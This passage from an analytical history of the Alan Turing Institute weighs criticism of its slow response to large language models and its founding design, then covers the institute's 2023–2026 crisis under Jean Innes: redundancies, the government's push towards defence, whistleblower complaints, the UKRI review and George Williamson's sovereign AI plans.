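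*How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), an unsigned blog post written from an insider's perspective, offers a better defence. It argues that nobody can predict which research will matter, just as nobody who funded the physics laboratory CERN expected it to produce the World Wide Web. This is a good reason not to blame the institute for failing to invent the transformer, but a weaker excuse for the years after 2020, when OpenAI had already shown what its much larger model GPT-3 could do.

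Chalmers overreached, however, when he wrote that the institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023. In 2021 Bertie Vidgen and Helen Margetts of the institute helped write HateCheck, a set of tests for software that detects hate speech. They tried it on detectors built from BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. The work shows that some of the institute's researchers were using and testing language models years before the criticism began. It is not evidence that the institute foresaw ChatGPT, because BERT classifies text and does not hold conversations.

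There is also evidence that the institute was considering what Britain should do about large language models. The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo from December 2022, warned that Britain was behind and said it should build its own capability. The council wrote that the institute had been consulting public bodies and companies through a programme on foundation models, the broad class of AI systems that includes large language models. That work had pointed to a need for a large computing facility, research on how to build the models, and more doctoral training.

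ChatGPT came out only on 30 November, and the memo cites GPT-3 instead, so the programme probably began before then. But the council described consultation and did not mention any model the institute had built. Smith sat on the council, so its account is not independent, though the council drafted it before the public attacks of 2023.

In February 2023 the institute held a symposium on language models that drew about 350 people. In BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023), an attendee joked that the whole of British machine learning research seemed to be there. Chalmers does not mention the symposium. His example is the institute's AI UK showcase that year, where Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, gave the only talk on generative AI.

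Turing 2.0 is harder to defend. Chalmers counted one reference to large language models in its 66 pages. The institute published the report a month after the symposium and nearly four months after ChatGPT's release. Its leaders may have written most of the text earlier, but they had time to add a page. Chalmers also points out that the AI Council left language models out of its 2021 roadmap for the government. Smith was on the council then, and he signed the foreword to Turing 2.0. Most plausibly, some of the institute's researchers followed language models closely while its leaders were slow to treat them as a priority. By September 2023, the month Smith was due to step down, The Alan Turing Institute (2023) was giving a House of Lords inquiry its researchers' views on language models.

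### The founding design and Smith's own choices

Chalmers mainly blamed the institute's troubles on its design. Its part-time academics often spent no more than a couple of days a week there, and a former employee described them to him as "sole traders" with little reason to work together. Chalmers also accused the institute of acting as a subsidised consultancy, with projects such as forecasting demand for British Airways flights and improving game recommendations for Samsung. According to the unsigned blog post, however, commercial partners kept returning and paid about £1 million a year each. Repeat business suggests the companies were satisfied, but Chalmers's objection was that they could have paid a consultancy for the same thing.

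The essay is a polemic, and most of its sources are unnamed. It shows what some insiders believed, but not how many agreed with them. Some of its evidence is also weak. Chalmers criticised the institute because Wooldridge admitted in January 2025 that he had not heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, but then had to add a correction saying that Wooldridge had left the previous summer. In *What went wrong with the Alan Turing Institute?* (2025), an online discussion of the essay, one reader suggested it would be fairer to judge the institute by whether its money had helped British research in general than by whether it could claim successes of its own. That is a sensible objection, because the institute was made up largely of other institutions' staff.

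Chalmers's criticism of the institute's design, though, has support from Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who had been involved since 2014 and is proud of much of the institute's work. In *Ten Years of Turing*, Crowcroft (2025) called the original set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. The founders had to cooperate with competitors, but the sums on offer were too small to influence how they behaved. The institute had no substantial computing facility of its own, and its money arrived either in small amounts or, as with AI for Science and Government, in amounts too large to manage. This diagnosis is probably right, since a hostile journalist and a loyal insider agree on it.

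Crowcroft also said the five-year review came two years late. A review in 2021 might have exposed the problems with vetoes and records while Smith still had time to act on them.

His most striking claim is that, about ten years earlier, Edinburgh was denied the chance to build the first large language model because storing a few terabytes of web text cost too much. If that is true, the institute's biggest missed opportunity came before Smith arrived. But the claim is a single line on a slide, and researchers did not invent the transformer until 2017, so a model from that time would have been very different from ChatGPT.

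In a later article for UnHerd (2025), Chalmers put much of the blame on the 2010–15 government, which he argued had handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of thinking seriously about what kind of institution it needed.

Some of the faults that EPSRC's review panel found had little to do with the founding contract. The panel saw no strategic approach to choosing partners and no clear route for many organisations that wanted to work with the institute. The institute had no single process for checking the quality of the advice and software it issued. The panel also could not identify a strategy for recruiting and developing staff, although staff numbers had nearly doubled in three years. Smith needed money and time to fix these faults, but there is no sign that he needed the founders' permission.

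## The handover to Jean Innes and the institute's crisis, 2023–2026

When Jean Innes took over, the institute had a new strategy but no delivery plan, and EPSRC's review was still under way. Two years later she announced her resignation, after staff protests and a cabinet minister's demand for more work on defence. Some of the institute's problems dated from its founding or from Smith's term, and others came from decisions that Innes, the board and ministers made after he left.

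### The handover

Smith does not appear to have left because of the attacks on the institute in the summer of 2023. Research Professional News reported that the search for a new director began as his five-year term neared its end, and that he was due to stand down that September. Innes later said she was already applying in February, months before Blair and Hague called for the government to wind the institute down.

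Innes trained as a chemist, with a doctorate from Cambridge and a fellowship at Stanford, then spent 12 years at the Treasury. She went on to work for Amazon, the property website Rightmove and the British AI company Faculty, where she managed machine learning projects for companies and public bodies. Unlike Smith, she had not made her name in research. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, sat on the appointment panel and called her "the outstanding candidate" in the Bayes Centre's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023).

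The date of the handover is slightly uncertain. The Bayes Centre, a data science centre in Edinburgh, published the news on 26 July 2023, and the Alan Turing Institute's profile of Innes says she joined as chief executive that month. But on 12 September she introduced herself to a House of Lords committee as the "incoming CEO". She most likely arrived in July, overlapped with Smith and took full charge when he left.

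### What Innes told the Lords

Innes gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee as it was opening an inquiry into large language models. She said that researchers had known about these models for some time before the public noticed them (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She did not mention any that the institute had built or planned to build. Most cutting-edge work was happening in companies, she said, and their budgets for staff and chips meant that "we cannot do what we have always done".

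She said the institute's role was to help society cope with the technology. Her examples were the guidance on explaining AI decisions, which she called no more than a useful contribution, and work on measuring online abuse, which had found that half of abusive tweets targeted 12 Premier League footballers. The near-term risks that worried her most were mass disinformation, sudden effects on jobs and large-scale cyberattacks. She pointed out that Britain had taken 12 years to legislate after the first test-tube baby, and said it did not have that long this time.

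Lord Lipsey asked about the growing criticism of the institute's sense of direction. "I do not accept the criticisms," Innes replied, and cited its work with MI5 and on air traffic control. Both were useful, but Lipsey had asked about direction, and her only answer to that was Turing 2.0, which she had inherited.

The government had already gone elsewhere for expertise. Another witness, Ian Hogarth, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million to spend. He said the technology department had one researcher with a machine learning background when he started. Within 11 weeks he had hired ten specialists in the most advanced AI. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, complained that excitement about the taskforce had drawn attention away from what existing public investments were doing. He had a point, but ministers evidently wanted technical staff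 inside government who could test the newest models, and they did not ask the institute to supply them.

### New money, then redundancies

Innes's first year brought two successes that had eluded Smith, and both owed much to the work of EPSRC's review panel. The founding universities agreed to change how the institute was governed, which, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), gave it more autonomy and a more varied board. In April 2024 the institute also won £100 million in core funding over five years, its first multi-year settlement since 2015. This averaged £20 million a year, twice the core grant in Smith's last full year and more than the minimum the panel had recommended.

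The institute also recruited four directors of science and innovation to lead its new priorities. It promised to do fewer things and to ask "why Turing?" of its work, which amounts to the additionality test. In the same report it admitted that its focus since 2015 had been "more diffuse", with some programmes cut off from one another, which it blamed partly on short-term funding. This was close to the criticism that Innes had rejected a year earlier. By this account, the portfolio had been scattered since the institute's founding and remained so under Smith, whose own strategy had set out to correct this.

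To do fewer things, the institute closed projects and cut jobs. In 2024 more than 90 employees complained to the board about a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. That would be about a quarter of the average workforce in Smith's last full year. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site and a weaker source, puts the cuts at up to 140 staff.

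The institute cut jobs just as its core funding rose. Core funding had been only about a fifth of its income in 2022–23, and many of its researchers depended on grants for particular projects. Smith's expansion may therefore have left jobs at risk when those grants ended. The available evidence does not show how many jobs were cut for that reason and how many because the new leaders wanted different work. Innes and the board were responsible for how the cuts were carried out.

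### The government's demand for defence work

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the board. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported that he wanted the institute to concentrate on defence, security, intelligence and "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Britain controls. He accepted that the institute was independent and had begun to reform, but said it had to deliver value for money. Staff who later complained to the charity regulator took the letter as a threat to the institute's funding, a five-year settlement that was then 15 months old.

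The same month, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further than Kyle, who mainly wanted the institute to work on different things. It wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", with a complete overhaul of its leadership and governance, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The think tank doubted that the institute could play a credible role in its existing form, even though the founders had agreed to governance reforms only the year before.

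The institute replied in August that it would step up its defence work. But it said it would continue "high-impact work in environment and healthcare" where this served the government's aims or the interests of its private and charitable funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Two of those funders were paying for research outside defence. The Lloyd's Register Foundation had recently begun a ten-year programme on engineering safety, and the Gates Foundation had committed more than $4 million to work on digital identity.

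Critics thought the change would damage Britain's wider ambitions in AI, as the title of Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* suggests. The institute's recent record partly supports them. The institute and the Met Office had built FastNet, an AI weather model that the institute said was about as accurate as the Met Office's existing global model for variables such as temperature and pressure. A project on public spending had produced a tool that the UN's development agency in Colombia used to advise on policy. Such work has little to do with defence, but it depends on the same ability to bring researchers and public bodies together.

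The best argument for the institute's turn to defence is that it could do work that others could not easily do. Many university departments can study health data, but an ordinary department would struggle to do secret work for several security agencies at once. The institute also had a long relationship with these agencies. These points justify making defence a large part of its work, but not letting it crowd out the rest. They also raise the question of why the government needs a charity for the job. Lawrence had made a similar point to the Lords in 2023, when he asked why the taskforce's security work did not belong in the Ministry of Defence.

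By October 2025 the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). It announced a mission to protect energy, transport and other essential networks from cyberattacks, and asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise the board on defence. The institute continued its environmental research, but now described the purpose of that work as a "sovereign capability" in forecasting.

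### The whistleblowers and Innes's resignation

In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission, Times Higher Education reported, citing the BBC. They also warned that the government's threats had put the institute in danger of collapse. The institute replied that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. That investigation did not settle the new complaint, which raised eight points and included events as recent as Kyle's letter.

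Innes announced on 4 September that she would step down. She said it was the "right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). She agreed to stay until later in the year while the board looked for a successor. By 5 September the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported.

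Two weeks after the announcement, Vallance, who had helped to choose Innes and was now a minister, said in a parliamentary answer that the institute had made progress but still needed to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Smith's strategy had promised much the same change two and a half years earlier. Innes bears some responsibility for how slowly the institute changed, though she spent part of that time waiting for the founders' consent and a funding decision that she did not control.

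Some employees thought her resignation would not solve the institute's problems. One told Times Higher Education that members of the board and the executive team had been in post for many years before she arrived, and that nothing would improve unless they left too. The chair, Doug Gurr, and the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had both taken up their posts under Smith, and Girolami was still in his when the 2023–24 annual report came out. This continuity does not show that either man caused the later disputes.

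The Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026, according to AcademicJobs. It gave the trustees formal advice and guidance about their duties. Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints* reported that Jennifer Sigafoos, who studies charity law, took this to mean that the regulator was not fully satisfied with what they had done. Formal advice is one of the commission's milder responses and is not in itself a finding that anyone misused money. AcademicJobs also reports that Gurr resigned on 1 April. The trustees handled the crisis after Smith had left, and it is unclear how far the leadership problems behind the complaint went back to his time.

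### The 2026 midterm review

Later that month UKRI published the conclusions of an independent review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and strong foundations, but said the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel made five main recommendations in response to problems with different histories.

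| Recommendation | How far back the problem goes |
|---|---|
| A single mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core | The scattered portfolio dates from the founding. The government's demand for a defence focus dates from 2025. |
| Stronger governance and more open decisions about priorities | The founders' vetoes dated from 2015. The 2024 reforms evidently did not solve everything. |
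| A return to outside scientific advice and scrutiny | The advisory board did not meet in 2020–21, under Smith. When outside advice later lapsed is unclear. |
| Closer work with important partners, including seats on the board | EPSRC's panel had already found weaknesses here at the end of Smith's term. |
| A way of measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC | Auditors found poor cost records in 2023. EPSRC shared some of the blame. |

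The verdict on strategy is the hardest to apply to Smith, because he could hardly have aligned his strategy with a policy that a different government adopted two years later. Defence was only one of the three Grand Challenges in Turing 2.0. Labour then came to power, tied research funding more closely to its own priorities, and treated defence as a source of growth in its industrial strategy of June 2025.

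The gap in scientific advice is more awkward for Smith, because outside experts might have pressed the institute on language models in the year the advisory board did not meet. But Vallance mentioned the institute's "scientific advisory groups" when Innes got the job, so it seems to have had some form of advice in 2023 and may have lost it only after Smith left.

UKRI told the institute to produce a plan, with measures of success, by September 2026, and said it would have the plan independently assessed. Charlotte Deane, who leads UKRI's work on AI, warned that the funder was prepared to make "difficult changes". In 2024, EPSRC, which is part of UKRI, had already demanded a plan with milestones.

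### George Williamson and sovereign AI

George Williamson became chief executive in 2026. He had previously run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, so his appointment fitted the institute's new mission closely. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October interview with the Guardian in which he said that the institute would focus mainly on national resilience, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states.

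Williamson argued that Britain should not depend entirely on AI that it could not inspect or control, or that others might switch off. In June, for example, the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

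In 2023 the Lords committee asked Hogarth whether there would ever be a British sovereign language model. He replied that training a leading model cost perhaps $100 million, and that adapting an older, openly available one might be a better use of public money. Williamson's idea of smaller models avoids most of that cost, but he still has to show what they would add. A company that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever a foreign government does, so the risk of a sudden cut-off applies mainly to models that stay on their developers' servers. The case for a British model is stronger where users need to know exactly how it was trained, as in defence.

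The institute has at least started to recruit. On 23 October 2026 it advertised a permanent job, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. Hogarth had told the Lords that private companies were offering the people he wanted ten times what government could pay, so the institute may find the post hard to fill. The advertisement came nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT. Smith was in charge for less than a year of that time, and his successors and the government share responsibility for the rest.

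Williamson was openly sceptical about the most extreme risks of AI, which Smith had left out of his foreword to Turing 2.0. He said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for human extinction.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. This may have been the independent assessment that UKRI had promised. If so, the institute must have given the reviewers a plan to assess. It is unclear whether the institute met its September deadline.
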